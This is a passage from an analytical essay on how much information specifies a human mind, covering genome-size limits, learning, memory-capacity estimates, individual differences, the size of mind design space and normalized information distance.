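The other response is stronger, because a decoder not tailored to humans can't supply a design specific to humans. Suppose we fix a decoder first and then pick one of 2^m possible designs at random. Fewer than 2^(m−k+1) designs can have codes of m−k bits or less, so the chance that the decoder saves at least k bits is below 2^(1−k), however complicated the decoder is. For a saving of 100 bits, the chance is less than one in 2^99.

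Byrnes gives the example of malnourished people, whose brains reduce the energy they spend on producing heat. This requires a connection between two specific groups of neurons, probably one in the hypothalamus and one in the brainstem. Nothing in the chemistry of proteins favours this connection over a useless one, such as one that gives hungry people goosebumps. The DNA therefore has to specify it, and the genome has room for only so many such details. Byrnes compares the genome to a spy's note that reads "85". An officer who intercepts the note can't decode it, but can infer from its length that it tells the spy's superiors little they don't already know.

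The weak point in this reply is that cells and genomes evolved together. Lizard DNA in a human egg would presumably not produce a lizard, so the egg may contain some design information of its own. Nobody has measured how much, but it is probably little, since the basic machinery for reading DNA is far older than brains and all animals share most of it. The known ways of passing on information outside the DNA sequence also seem to carry little. Malmesbury also guesses that cell structure contributes little, but because selection doesn't act on it the way it acts on DNA.

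The biochemistry that decodes the human genome affects what the genome's length implies about other minds, even if that biochemistry contains nothing specifically human. The genome is a short description of a human when decoded by the biochemistry of life on Earth. With a different biochemistry, the shortest description might be longer by the length of a translator between the two biochemistries. The genome's size is therefore better evidence about which animals could exist on Earth than about minds that evolved elsewhere.

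### Physical constants and the womb

In an online discussion of the Kurzweil dispute, one participant argued that part of the brain's design could be located in the physical constants on which chemistry depends. A constant can have endlessly many digits. The first 30 billion digits of the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, could hold about 100 billion bits, many times more than the genome. The universe we observe must permit observers, so its constants might have values that lead to brains. A slight change in a constant would alter the course of a game of billiards, and over billions of years it might determine whether intelligent life appears.

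This argument conflates what it took for humans to arise with what it takes to rebuild one. Changing the billionth digit of a physical constant may well have led to a history without humans. But a human egg would almost certainly still develop in the same way, because growing neurons have to work despite the constant jostling of their atoms, which disturbs them far more than the changed digit could. The constants are also the same for humans, parrots and octopuses, so they can't explain why these animals have different brains. For rebuilding a human, we can treat the constants as part of the reference machine. The argument still raises a problem for the recurrence inference, because a design can have a short description even if the history that produced it was very unlikely.

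The womb probably adds little to the genome's information about the design that all humans share. A fetus needs the right hormones and nutrients to develop, but they seem to determine whether the brain works at all more than how it works. The mother's body also grew from a human genome, so a description that includes the genome already includes most of what is needed to specify a womb. Conditions that vary between pregnancies can add information about an individual, but not about the shared design.

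### Unfolding and learning

Learning is a much larger source of information, and it lets an adult brain hold far more than its genome. In the debate over Malmesbury's essay, Byrnes contrasted learning with unfolding a seed. The video game Minecraft generates a whole landscape from a single number, its seed. The landscape may look intricate, but to get a particular useful arrangement that takes 100 bits to specify, in a particular place, we have to try about 2^100 seeds. Similarly, random DNA produces proteins that fold in complicated ways but do nothing useful. On his account, unfolding a seed adds no useful design but learning does, so a small genome can build a learning algorithm that eventually contains much more useful information than the genome, just as the code for training an AI model can be far shorter than the trained model.

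*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) simulated unfolding together with learning and found that networks grown from a compact artificial genome were 8.4 times as likely to be competent as randomly wired ones. Letting connections change with activity allowed the networks to adapt further during their lifetimes, but their initial wiring still mattered most. The 8.4 figure is rough because only 65 of the random networks were competent and their connection strengths followed a different distribution.

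Byrnes's distinction doesn't quite match the mathematics, because the inequality covers every computation, including learning. Learning can raise K substantially only if it takes in data or chance events. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without any human games. As Finzi and colleagues point out, the rules of chess and the learning algorithm are easy to describe, yet the trained network contains megabytes of information. If the program's random numbers come from a generator with a short seed, K for the trained network is hardly greater than K for the code that trains it. In this sense, AlphaZero's training also unfolds a seed, but the result is very useful.

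AlphaZero's training tests moves by whether they help to win, whereas Minecraft doesn't test its landscapes against any goal. I'd therefore draw the line between processes that select for something and processes that don't. Byrnes's argument works for protein folding, which selects for nothing. It also explains why a brain can learn useful things that neither its genome nor its surroundings contain in usable form.

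To measure what computation can add, Finzi and colleagues define epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing time can extract from data. They measure it as the length of the model that gives the shortest total description of the data within the time limit. Whatever that model fails to predict counts as random.

They illustrated this with cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on or off according to a fixed rule based on the states of each cell and its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so each takes 8 bits to specify. The team ran three of them for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The models quickly learned rule 15, which produces a regular pattern, and made no progress on rule 30, whose output was effectively random for them. They improved slowly but steadily on rule 54 and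 learned a great deal of structure from it.

So an 8-bit rule can produce a lot for an observer to learn even though it tests nothing. This supports part of Myers's argument, that a brain with a short description can still be very hard to understand or predict. It doesn't refute Byrnes, because structure need not be useful, and Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular task.

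### What the genome cannot specify

If much of the mind is learned, the genome has to influence it without containing a description of what will be learned. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that the genome therefore can't directly specify many supposedly innate values. Suppose engineers want to build an AI that values trees. The AI will probably learn a concept of a tree, but before training nobody can say which parts of the network will represent it, so nobody can write code that detects when the AI is thinking about trees. The same problem applies to the genome and death. People learn the concept of death, and it probably doesn't form in a predictable place in the brain. Turner therefore thinks the genome can't contain instructions for a circuit that produces fear in response to thoughts of death. He says the same about thoughts of seeking power, cheating on a partner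 or having lower status than somebody else.

Signals from the senses, by contrast, arrive at predictable places, so a circuit attached to the output of the retina could detect a cute face and trigger a reward. *Complex computation from developmental priors* lists some behaviour that animals seem to have from the start: mice react to looming shapes, newly hatched turtles head for the sea, and humans recognise face-like shapes in the womb.

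Turner disputes the objection that concepts may reliably form in roughly the same place in everyone, because the brains of people blind from birth divide up functions very differently. A circuit that detected the concept of a person by its usual location in sighted people would fail in blind people, yet blind people also care about others. He put the probability that the genome has access to several of these mental events at 4%, raised it to 8% after a discussion, and later lowered it to 3%.

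Those numbers seem to reflect too much confidence, because evolution has indirect methods that don't require the genome to locate a finished concept. An innate circuit can be crude if it only has to work briefly, while the concept is forming. Newly hatched birds that follow the first large moving object usually end up attached to their mother, although their DNA contains no description of her. Fear of snakes may work in a similar way. On one account, the visual system directs extra attention to snake-like shapes, which makes people more likely to learn to fear snakes. Controls for hunger and other bodily needs also evolved long before a large cortex did, and evolution could connect the new learning system to them.

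Turner's argument is mainly about access, so a longer genome would not necessarily solve the problem. It suggests that the innate part of our values consists of fairly simple signals and biases, but leaves open whether evolution made the most of them. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that animals are under pressure to be born with as much ability as possible, which would favour packing a lot of innate behaviour into the available DNA.

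### Do simple rewards imply simple values?

Even if our innate rewards have a short description, our values may not. An AI with a very simple training objective can learn complicated things from complicated data, and people learn from about two decades of experience before they are adults. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) proposes that human values are mostly concepts we learn through language, and that these concepts come to influence behaviour partly through associations with basic rewards. The essay describes itself as speculative and almost certainly wrong in many details, but if it is broadly right, most of the information in a person's values comes from what they have heard and read.

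Some alignment researchers distinguish between values and their generators, the innate machinery that produces values from experience. The generators could be simple even if the values are not. In principle, we could rebuild somebody's values from the generators and a record of the person's experience, except for the effects of chance events in development, but we could not rebuild them from the generators alone. People in the Stone Age had nearly the same genes as we do, but many of their values were probably different.

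How complex this makes our values depends on whether we limit computing time. With unlimited time, even the experience might have a fairly short description, because we could simulate the universe from its physical laws. The description would still have to record any chance events and specify where in the simulation to find the person, and we don't know how many bits that would take. With limited time, we couldn't run this simulation, so we would have to include the experience itself or describe the resulting values directly. Either could take far more bits than the rewards.

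Chess is a small example of the same effect. The rules fit on a page, and a player with unlimited time could use them to work out the best move in every position. To play well with only a minute per move, a player needs to have learned openings and tactics, which take much more space to write down.

The limited version is usually more relevant to which minds could arise, because evolution and development have to run in real time. But the short description of the generators still matters, because a child's brain actually runs them and arrives at adult values within about 20 years. The child can't derive its surroundings from the laws of physics, so they have to be there already. A species with innate rewards like ours might therefore develop quite different values if it grew up in a different world.

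### Which reading of human psychology the genome limits

The genome limits the first of the three readings of human psychology, the species-typical design. If we count only what is innate, the description of that design can be no longer than the genome plus a general-purpose decoder. The genome does not limit the complexity of one adult's mind, which also contains what the person has learned and the results of chance, or of adult behaviour, which also depends on learning.

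The size of the genome limits less of the mind's species-typical design than it seems to, because the effects of surroundings that everyone shares will look innate. In the 1960s Marshall Segall and colleagues tested people in 16 societies on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them appear different in length. American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers of the Kalahari showed no measurable illusion. The researchers suggested that people acquire the illusion by growing up among the square corners of buildings. If every society had lived in such buildings, psychologists might have concluded that the illusion was innate and looked for it in the genome.

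## How much information sets one adult human mind apart from another?

Published estimates of the information in an adult's brain or memory differ by a factor of billions, mainly because they measure different things. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated how much storage a computer emulation of a brain would need. Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated how much people retain from experience. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated how much people retain from learning one language. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated how fast people take in and use information, and from that how much anyone could acquire in a lifetime.

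| Work | What the figure covers | Bits | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Connections and current state of a simulated brain | 6.4 × 10¹⁶ | 8,000 terabytes |
| Zheng and Meister | Strengths of all synapses | 5 × 10¹⁴ | About 60 terabytes |
| Zheng and Meister | Genome plus a century of learning | 3.8 × 10¹⁰ | Under 5 gigabytes |
| Landauer | Retained memories | About 10⁹ | About 125 megabytes |
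| Mollica and Piantadosi | Knowledge of English | 1.25 × 10⁷ | About 1.5 megabytes |

These are all totals for one person. To find how much information sets that person apart, we have to subtract the information other people also have, and the amount to subtract depends on what each total includes.

### Counting synapses

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) define a whole brain emulation as a model that matches a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. They report that the methods for recording, mapping and emulating brains have all advanced substantially since 2008, but the level of detail is still a choice, and the storage an emulation needs depends almost entirely on it. In Sandberg and Bostrom's table, a model of the connections between 100,000 brain regions takes 30 megabytes, while one that tracks every molecule takes 3 × 10¹⁴ terabytes. The 8,000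 terabytes are for a network of neurons that exchange brief electrical pulses. It has 10¹⁵ connections at 8 bytes each, with four bytes recording which neurons are connected and four recording the connection's current state.

Zheng and Meister's figure for synapses is 128 times smaller because they assume a tenth as many connections and allow 5 bits for each instead of 64. They describe it as a vast overestimate of the brain's capacity, since not every combination of strengths would produce a viable brain. But the 5 bits record only a synapse's strength. Identifying which of 10¹¹ neurons it connects to takes another 37 bits, so a plain list of the wiring would be about eight times longer than their figure.

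These counts are like the size of an uncompressed file, and a much shorter description might work just as well. People who have had one hemisphere of the brain removed or disconnected to treat epilepsy typically recover well, which suggests considerable spare capacity. But connections that formed by chance can't be compressed. Much of the 8,000 terabytes could describe such connections, which make brains physically different without necessarily making the people different.

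### Counting what people remember

Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, explains that Landauer estimated memory by comparing what people took in with what they later remembered, rather than by studying synapses. In the experiments he analysed, people read text, looked at pictures, or heard words, music and nonsense syllables, then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were multiple choice, so even a vague memory could help. The scores of people who had never seen the material showed how many answers could be guessed correctly. Landauer divided the information retained by the time spent studying and got about two bits per second for every kind of material.

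Learning two bits per second through 70 years of waking hours adds up to about 3 billion bits, or 1.4 billion after allowing for forgetting. The calculation assumes that people learn all day at the rate they manage in an experiment, which seems generous. But Merkle points out that it omits working memory and motor skills such as riding a bicycle. The title of Landauer's 1988 reply to a critic describes his figure as an estimate of how much people remember, "not of underlying cognitive capacities". He also speculated that people can retrieve facts so flexibly because their brains have far more hardware than storage alone requires. If so, his small figure for what people remember and a much larger one for the brain's hardware could both be right.

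Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that a child has to remove 12.5 million bits of uncertainty to know English, nearly all of it about the meanings of words. They assume that an adult knows 40,000 words and idioms, and that learning each meaning amounts to locating it in a space of 300 dimensions, at about one bit per dimension, which gives 12 million bits. As a lower bound, they suppose that children are born with all 40,000 concepts and only have to match them with the right words, which still takes about 550,000 bits. The total could be from 0.8 to 41 million bits, and it omits intonation, the conventions of conversation and knowledge of which words tend to occur together.

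They estimate that grammar takes only about 700 bits. They took 111 textbook sentences, chosen to cover the main structures of English, and counted the ways of grouping the words in each one into nested pairs. A three-word sentence has two possible groupings, so specifying the right one takes one bit. This method probably underestimates the information in grammar, because somebody who had memorised the 111 correct groupings would have all 700 bits and might still be unable to parse a new sentence. The shortest set of rules that handles new sentences could be considerably longer than 700 bits.

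All English speakers share most of these 12.5 million bits. They make up a good part of a description of an English speaker that starts from the genome, but very little of one that starts from another English speaker.

### Ten bits per second

The rate at which a person takes in information can limit the description length of their mind, because they can't store more than they take in. Zheng and Meister put the rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. A fast typist, for example, produces 120 words per minute, or ten characters per second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Zheng and Meister treat the force of each keystroke as noise because it doesn't change the text. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded first inspect it, and one record holder took in the cube's 65 bits in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits per second. Other tasks in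 their survey range from 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to as many as 50 for recognising objects, so 10 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The rate is this low partly because it counts only choices at the level of the task, such as which face of the cube to turn next. As Jiang (2026) notes in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, it leaves out the grip, muscle coordination and corrections by touch that carry out the choice. A short sentence can also convey far more than its own few bits, because the speaker and the listener already share a language and a situation. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks and memories.

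Zheng and Meister estimate a limit on storage by imagining a person who absorbs 10 bits per second, day and night, for 100 years. That person would acquire about 32 billion bits. Adding 6 billion bits for the whole genome brings the total to just under 5 gigabytes, about a ten-thousandth of their figure for synapses.

Zheng and Meister respond to the objection that people also learn a great deal without noticing it. They cite an experiment in which raising kittens among vertical stripes altered the wiring of their visual cortex. Learning that edges lie within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180 conveys only log₂(180/40), or about two bits, and because the same statistics hold across the whole visual field, the brain doesn't have to learn them separately for each point. This answers the objection well for the statistics of images, but less convincingly for skills such as balance, which people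 acquire through years of continuous feedback from their own bodies.

The 5 gigabytes also leave out chance events in development, some of which affect behaviour. For example, a random difference in brain wiring might make someone more easily frightened, even though they neither inherited nor learned that trait.

### From a generic brain to one person

In *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, Gwern Branwen asks how many more bits it would take to turn an encoding of an average human brain into a specific person. This number is the conditional complexity of the person given the average brain. Gwern suspects that it is low, in which case diaries, emails and test results might be enough to reconstruct somebody without scanning their brain. This would be hopeless if people differed by anything like 8,000 terabytes, because somebody who typed 100 words per minute through every waking hour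 for 80 years would produce only about 22 gigabytes of text.

Gwern's first evidence is that people differ little in their DNA. One person's genome has about 5 million small differences from a standard reference and about 2,500 larger ones, so recording it takes little space if the reference is already available. A common genetic test, which reads 500,000 positions with three possible values each, produces only about 100 kilobytes of information. Yet these small differences have large effects. In twin studies covering thousands of traits, from blood chemistry to personality, genetic differences account for about 50% of the variation on average, and the family environment siblings share accounts for another 17%.

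If a trait and its predictor both follow a normal distribution, a predictor that explains half of the variance in the trait supplies only half a bit of information about it. In general, explaining a proportion R² of the variance supplies −½ log₂(1 − R²) bits, so even explaining 90% would supply only 1.7 bits. If we could use a genome to predict half of the variance in each of several thousand traits, we would learn at most a few thousand bits about the person, and probably fewer because many of the traits overlap.

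The same applies to Gwern's evidence that people's traits can be predicted from the traces they leave. Facebook "likes" predict someone's personality about as well as ratings by people who know them, and much of the information in somebody's tweets also appears in the tweets of the accounts they interact with. In one study, a small sample of Facebook posts predicted 13% of the variance in IQ, which is a tenth of a bit of information about IQ, and 9% to 17% of the variance in the five standard dimensions of personality.

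Gwern also argues that a few measurements predict a lot about a person, and puts the information in an IQ score at 1.42 bits. That figure is actually in natural units (nats), equal to about 2 bits, and it depends on the scale of measurement. An IQ score recorded to the nearest point on the usual scale carries about 6 bits. At either size, a large set of such scores would fit in a kilobyte, as Gwern says.

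But a kilobyte of scores can identify a person without describing them. There are about 8 billion people, so 33 bits are enough to give each of them a different number. That number would specify one person if we already had a complete description of everyone on Earth, but if we had only a generic brain to start from, we could learn almost nothing about the person from it. Two people with identical scores on every test could still have grown up on different continents and have no memory in common.

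Gwern accepts that scores for IQ and personality come nowhere near preserving a person's identity, but argues that much of what the scores miss doesn't matter. People answer the same questionnaire differently from one day to the next, and these random fluctuations hardly seem part of who they are. This seems right. Gwern also thinks we can do without forgotten experiences, because any that were important will have left visible effects. For instance, if childhood abuse has left somebody unable to form romantic relationships, a record of their life will show the inability. That argument is weaker, because a record shows only how somebody reacted to what happened to them. It would miss, for example, a disposition to panic in a shipwreck in someone who never went to sea.

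How many bits separate one person from another therefore depends on what we want to describe. If we want the exact wiring, starting from a generic brain may not save many bits, because the details left to chance vary independently from one brain to the next. For what a person remembers and would do, Landauer's estimate suggests about a billion bits, minus everything that other people also know. That is small compared with 8,000 terabytes, but the second section put the innate design of the human brain at only 10 million to a billion bits. So what one person has learned could take as many bits to describe as the design that all humans share, or more.

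### Models of particular people

We can also test how much information it takes to imitate somebody. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a large language model and asked it to answer surveys as that person would. The participants answered the same surveys twice, two weeks apart. On the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about American attitudes, participants repeated their own answers about 81% of the time. The model matched their answers about 69% of the time, or about 85% as often as they matched themselves.

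The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. At five characters per word and one bit per character, that is roughly 30,000 bits, far less than a billion. But models given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology already scored 71%, so most of the success came from a few facts and what the language model had learned about people in general. Survey respondents also choose from short lists of answers. The result shows that a short description can predict a person's stated attitudes fairly well, but not that 30,000 bits contain the person's memories or skills, or what they would do in a situation that no survey covers.

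*Centaur*, a model that Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented in 2025, is a better test of how much people have in common. They trained a language model on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, it predicted the choices of people left out of the training data better than specialised models of cognition did. A model fitted to some people would not predict others' choices so well unless they approached these tasks in similar ways. However, researchers design laboratory tasks to bring out general features of cognition, so the tasks probably make people look more alike than they are in the rest of their lives.

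### Why sex keeps complex adaptations nearly universal

Evolutionary biology suggests that a generic brain is a good starting point for describing anyone. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, set out to reconcile a universal human nature with the fact that every person is genetically unique. Building a complex adaptation, such as the eye or the machinery of an emotion, takes many genes, and sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation. If the necessary genes varied from person to person, hardly anyone would inherit the full set, so the adaptation would rarely work and selection could not maintain it.

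Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of an adaptation that needs six genes, each carried independently by 10% of the population. The chance of one person having all six is one in a million. If 99% of the population carried each gene, the chance would be 94%. Complex adaptations therefore have to evolve in steps. A gene that only works in combination with another gives little advantage until the other is common, so each part usually spreads through most of the population before selection strongly favours the next. At any given time, most of the variation consists of single genes that adjust machinery everyone has.

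Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein must have had very nearly the same brain design as a village idiot. He also cites the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of human universals, which includes telling stories, making promises and becoming sexually jealous. He notes that people in every known culture express joy, fear and anger with the same facial expressions. These observations fit the argument, but similar surroundings could also explain some of them.

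The rule has exceptions. A gene that depends on another gene can start to spread when only a fifth of the population carries that other gene, provided it does no harm in everyone else. Its average advantage is then only a fifth of what it would be if everyone carried the other gene. Two complex designs can also coexist, as in men and women, if everyone carries the genes for both and a switch selects one during development. Some species of wasp have winged males and wingless males that look like different animals. The set of genes has to be nearly universal, but the adults that develop from it can differ a great deal.

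Some evolutionary psychologists think the argument underrates human variation. *Evolutionary Psychology and Normal Science* describes how Lars Penke, Bo Winegard and others argue that a universal human nature conflicts with the high heritability of many psychological traits. Tooby and Cosmides regard much of this variation as genetic noise around a level typical of the species. For example, everyone could have the machinery for pity, while genes make some people feel it more strongly than others. High heritability is compatible with this view because it measures what causes the differences between people, not how large or complex they are. Salmon and Hehman (2026), in *Adaptive calibration in a world of human universals*, likewise argue that evolutionary accounts can include both universals and variation, since shared mechanisms can develop differently in different environments.

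Bolhuis, Brown and colleagues (2011), in *Darwin in Mind*, raise two further problems for Tooby and Cosmides's argument. The first is that natural selection has recently spread new variants of many human genes, so human nature did not stop evolving in the Stone Age. This weakens the argument only slightly, since a single variant can spread quickly without building a new mechanism with many parts. The second problem is more serious because, according to Bolhuis and colleagues, experiments often favour general learning processes over many specialised modules. If they are right, the inherited design that all humans share may contain fewer complex psychological adaptations than Tooby and Cosmides supposed, and growing up in similar surroundings would explain more of the likeness between people.

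However many adaptations there are, the argument is that people resemble one another because they belong to one interbreeding population. Members of a sexually reproducing species on another planet should, for the same reason, have nearly the same complex adaptations as each other. But the argument gives no reason to expect those adaptations to resemble ours, because the two species would never have exchanged genes. All 8 billion people inherited their design from the same ancestors, so their likeness is not evidence that minds like theirs would evolve a second time.

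## Does the size of mind space show that minds can be almost anything?

People resemble one another because they share ancestors, so we could know people thoroughly and still know little about how much minds in general can differ. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, argued that minds can differ almost without limit. He pictured a map on which all humans fit into a tiny dot. An ellipse around the dot contains minds that are smarter than ours but still recognisably people, a larger region contains the minds those people might grow into, and the rest of the map contains everything else that could count as a mind.

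To put a size on the space of possible minds, he considered only those whose makeup can be specified in a trillion bits or less. A claim about all of these minds, he wrote, has 2^(10^12) chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true. That number has about 301 billion digits. He concluded that we should avoid saying either that all minds do something or that no minds do.

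Later versions of the argument use smaller numbers. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an entry in an online reference work, starts from a billion yes-or-no design choices, which would give 2^(10^9) different minds. Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* quotes another version with a million bits. The exponent fell from a trillion to a million without changing the conclusion, so its exact size can't matter much to the argument. None of the three numbers is an estimate of the description length of any actual mind.

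The argument is a good reason to distrust generalisations from introspection. Somebody who wonders what any mind would do tends to imagine being in its place, and so gets an answer about humans. But the argument doesn't support claims about which minds will ever exist, or about what most minds are like, which Arbital explicitly leaves open. If all but one of the 2^(10^12) minds cared about honesty, "all minds care about honesty" would be false, but a mind picked at random would almost certainly care about it.

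The number is also a count of bit strings, not minds. Most strings do nothing interesting when a computer runs them. Gyges compares a randomly drawn string to an untrained neural network, which outputs nothing or noise. Many of the strings that do encode minds differ only trivially, like the first section's minds with different favourite numbers. If one of those minds can remember its past, so can all the others, so having more of them doesn't make the claim "every mind has a memory" any more likely to be false.

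### Claims that might hold for every mind

A large number of cases counts against a general claim only if the cases can differ in the relevant way. In 1770 Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved that every whole number is the sum of four squares. There are 2^(10^12) whole numbers below 2^(10^12), and none of them is an exception. Some general claims about minds can also be proved. If minds are programs, no mind of any length can correctly tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop, because no program can.

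Arbital's version also requires every combination of its billion yes-or-no choices to work. If a choice about memory restricts the choices about learning, and those restrict the choices about planning, there could be far fewer than 2^(10^9) minds.

Whether a claim is true of every mind also depends on what counts as a mind. An early reader of Yudkowsky's essay complained that Yudkowsky never explained this. Yudkowsky counted human brains as minds, excluded natural selection, and was unsure about AIXI, a theoretical agent with infinite computing power. Yampolskiy defines a mind as an intelligence with knowledge of its environment, so by his definition every mind has such knowledge. Yudkowsky objects to people who protect a favourite generalisation by declaring that exceptions aren't minds. His objection is fair, but a definition can also have consequences that nobody intended.

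Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result of this sort. They define an agent only by its competence. Its environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. The agent receives goals that consist of up to n steps in order, or a choice between several such sequences. It qualifies if its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. They prove that anyone who can observe how such an agent would respond to different goals can work out the probabilities that govern its environment. If an action leads to a certain state with probability P, the error in the estimate is at most

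√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

We can estimate the probability of an event in an agent's world by repeatedly offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Because the agent is competent, its first action shows which goal is easier to achieve, and enough of these choices reveal the probability. For an event that happens half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 10% on goals of up to 101 steps would reveal the probability to within about 0.075. So the agent's behaviour must contain a model of its world, whatever its architecture or origin.

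This general claim holds however large mind space is, but it has limits. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the full state of its environment, an assumption that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes. Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because even a perfect one need not reveal anything about how its world works. Two competent agents in the same world must have some information about it in common, but they could still want completely different things.

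The physicist David Deutsch makes the much bolder claim that humans are universal explainers, which means that we can in principle understand anything that any mind can. The model for this idea is the universal computer. Once a machine can run every program, a better machine may be faster or have more memory, but it can't compute anything that the first one couldn't. According to *David Deutsch & Humanity's Infinite Reach*, this implies that there is no categorical difference between us and any alien species or superintelligent AI. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch said that humans and artificial general intelligence "have the same range".

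Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Deutsch, doubted that people can extend the memory and speed of their brains as far as this requires. Deutsch answered that we can use computers, just as people have used pencil and paper for centuries. A participant who quotes this answer in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* replied that the understanding would then belong to the person and the pencil together. Yampolskiy argues that because a human brain has a finite number of states, some minds must have too many states for a human to understand them fully.

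*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* also objects that if Deutsch were wrong, we couldn't discover it. If there were an idea that no human could think of, no human could offer it as a counterexample. This doesn't refute him, but it makes our failure to find such an idea weak evidence for his view.

Even if Deutsch is right, minds with the same range could have very different psychologies. Two universal computers can run all the same programs, yet one may be forecasting the weather while the other plays chess. Deutsch includes feelings in the range, arguing that somebody who couldn't feel love could come to feel it with a device that replaced the missing brain circuit. But that claim is about what a mind could become after a modification, so it doesn't limit what unmodified minds are like. Universality may also take up little of a mind's description. A universal computer needs only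 22 instructions, and although nobody knows how much more a universal explainer would need, most of the species-typical human design could be unrelated to universality.

### How large is the human dot?

Yudkowsky doesn't calculate the size of the dot that contains all humans. The following reconstruction does, using the fact that there are fewer than 2^(d+1) programs of at most d bits.

Let h be a specification of the species-typical human design. Another design y lies within d bits of h if K(y|h), the length of the shortest program that turns h into y, is at most d. There are fewer than 2^(d+1) programs of at most d bits, and each turns h into at most one design, so fewer than 2^(d+1) designs lie within d bits of h.

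Suppose d is 40 million bits, or 5 megabytes. That radius is probably large enough to include chimpanzees. About 1% of their bases differ from ours, and listing which bases differ and how would take roughly 0.1 bits per base. For the 8.2% of the genome that selection appears to preserve, that comes to 25 million bits.

Fewer than 2^(40,000,001) designs lie within it. This upper bound has about 12 million digits, so it allows an enormous number of human-like minds. But there are 2^(10^12) strings of a trillion bits, a number with 301 billion digits. The designs near h therefore make up less than one in 2^(999,959,999,999) of them.

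More generous assumptions hardly change this. About 100 billion people have ever lived. If we draw a separate circle of 40 million bits around each person's innate design, the limit rises only from 2^(40,000,001) to 2^(40,000,038), even if none of the circles overlap. If we widen the radius to 10 billion bits, the share is still less than one in 2^(989 billion).

The dot is tiny, but so are the dots around other things, because the same limit applies to the designs within 40 million bits of an octopus or a spreadsheet program. According to a theorem in *Information Distance* (2010), almost every pair of members in a large set with a short description is about as far apart as the size of the set allows. In the set of all trillion-bit strings, for example, almost any two strings are about a trillion bits apart. Humans are isolated in this space, but no more so than a typical member of it, so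 we can't infer from our isolation that human psychology is peculiar.

We also shouldn't conclude that there are 2^(40,000,000) interestingly different human-like minds. *Information Distance* proves that the number of objects within d bits of any given object comes close to the upper limit, but the neighbours in the proof are the original object with arbitrary strings of bits attached. If the object is a specification of a human, most of its neighbours could be the same design with different meaningless labels. The calculation counts distinct objects, and nobody knows how many distinct psychologies are among them.

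This calculation doesn't use the length of the human description. As the first section explained, that length limits the number of minds at least as simple as ours. If the human design takes 10 million bits, the low end of the range in the second section, fewer than 2^(10,000,001) objects are at least as simple as we are. If it takes a billion bits, the limit is 2^(1,000,000,001). Neither figure limits the number of more complex minds.

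### Why closeness in bits is not likeness of mind

Whether 40 million bits is a small distance depends on how long the human description is. If that description is a billion bits long, a design within 40 million bits of ours has nearly everything in common with us. But if it is only 10 million bits long, a 40-million-bit program is long enough to describe something unrelated from scratch. The circle would then include every mind, however alien, with a description of up to about 40 million bits.

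The obvious remedy is to use a relative distance. Vitányi, Balbach and colleagues (2008), in *Normalized Information Distance*, define one as

e(x, y) = max{K(x|y), K(y|x)} / max{K(x), K(y)}.

This distance runs from 0 for objects that are as similar as possible to 1 for objects with nothing in common. The numerator uses the larger of the two conditional complexities because one object can be easy to produce from the other even when the two are very different. A short instruction turns the *Mona Lisa* into a blank canvas, but turning a blank canvas into the *Mona Lisa* requires a description of the whole painting. Similarly, an empty program is not close to a human mind just because "delete everything" is a short instruction.

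The denominator adjusts for size. Vitányi and colleagues give the example of two related bacteria, *E. coli* and *H. influenzae*, whose genomes have about 4.8 million and 1.8 million bases. With the absolute distance, the difference in length outweighs what they share, so *H. influenzae* appears closer to an unrelated microbe with a genome of similar size than to *E. coli*.

The length of the human description does limit how many minds can be near ours when we use the relative distance. Li, Chen and colleagues require in *The Similarity Metric* that fewer than 2^(eK(x)+1) objects lie within relative distance e of an object x. If the human design takes a billion bits, a relative distance of 0.04 gives the same limit as before, 2^(40,000,001). If it takes 10 million bits, the limit falls to 2^(400,001). A mind with a shorter description has fewer close variants because there is less in it to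 vary.

Nobody can compute this distance exactly, because K is uncomputable, but ordinary compression software can approximate it. Two files are close if compressing them together takes much less space than compressing them separately. Vitányi and colleagues used this method on the mitochondrial DNA of 20 mammals and got a family tree that agrees with the accepted classification. When they applied it to translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it grouped English with the Romance languages, because English has borrowed so many words from French and Latin. That similarity is real, but historians of languages classify English by descent, as a Germanic language.

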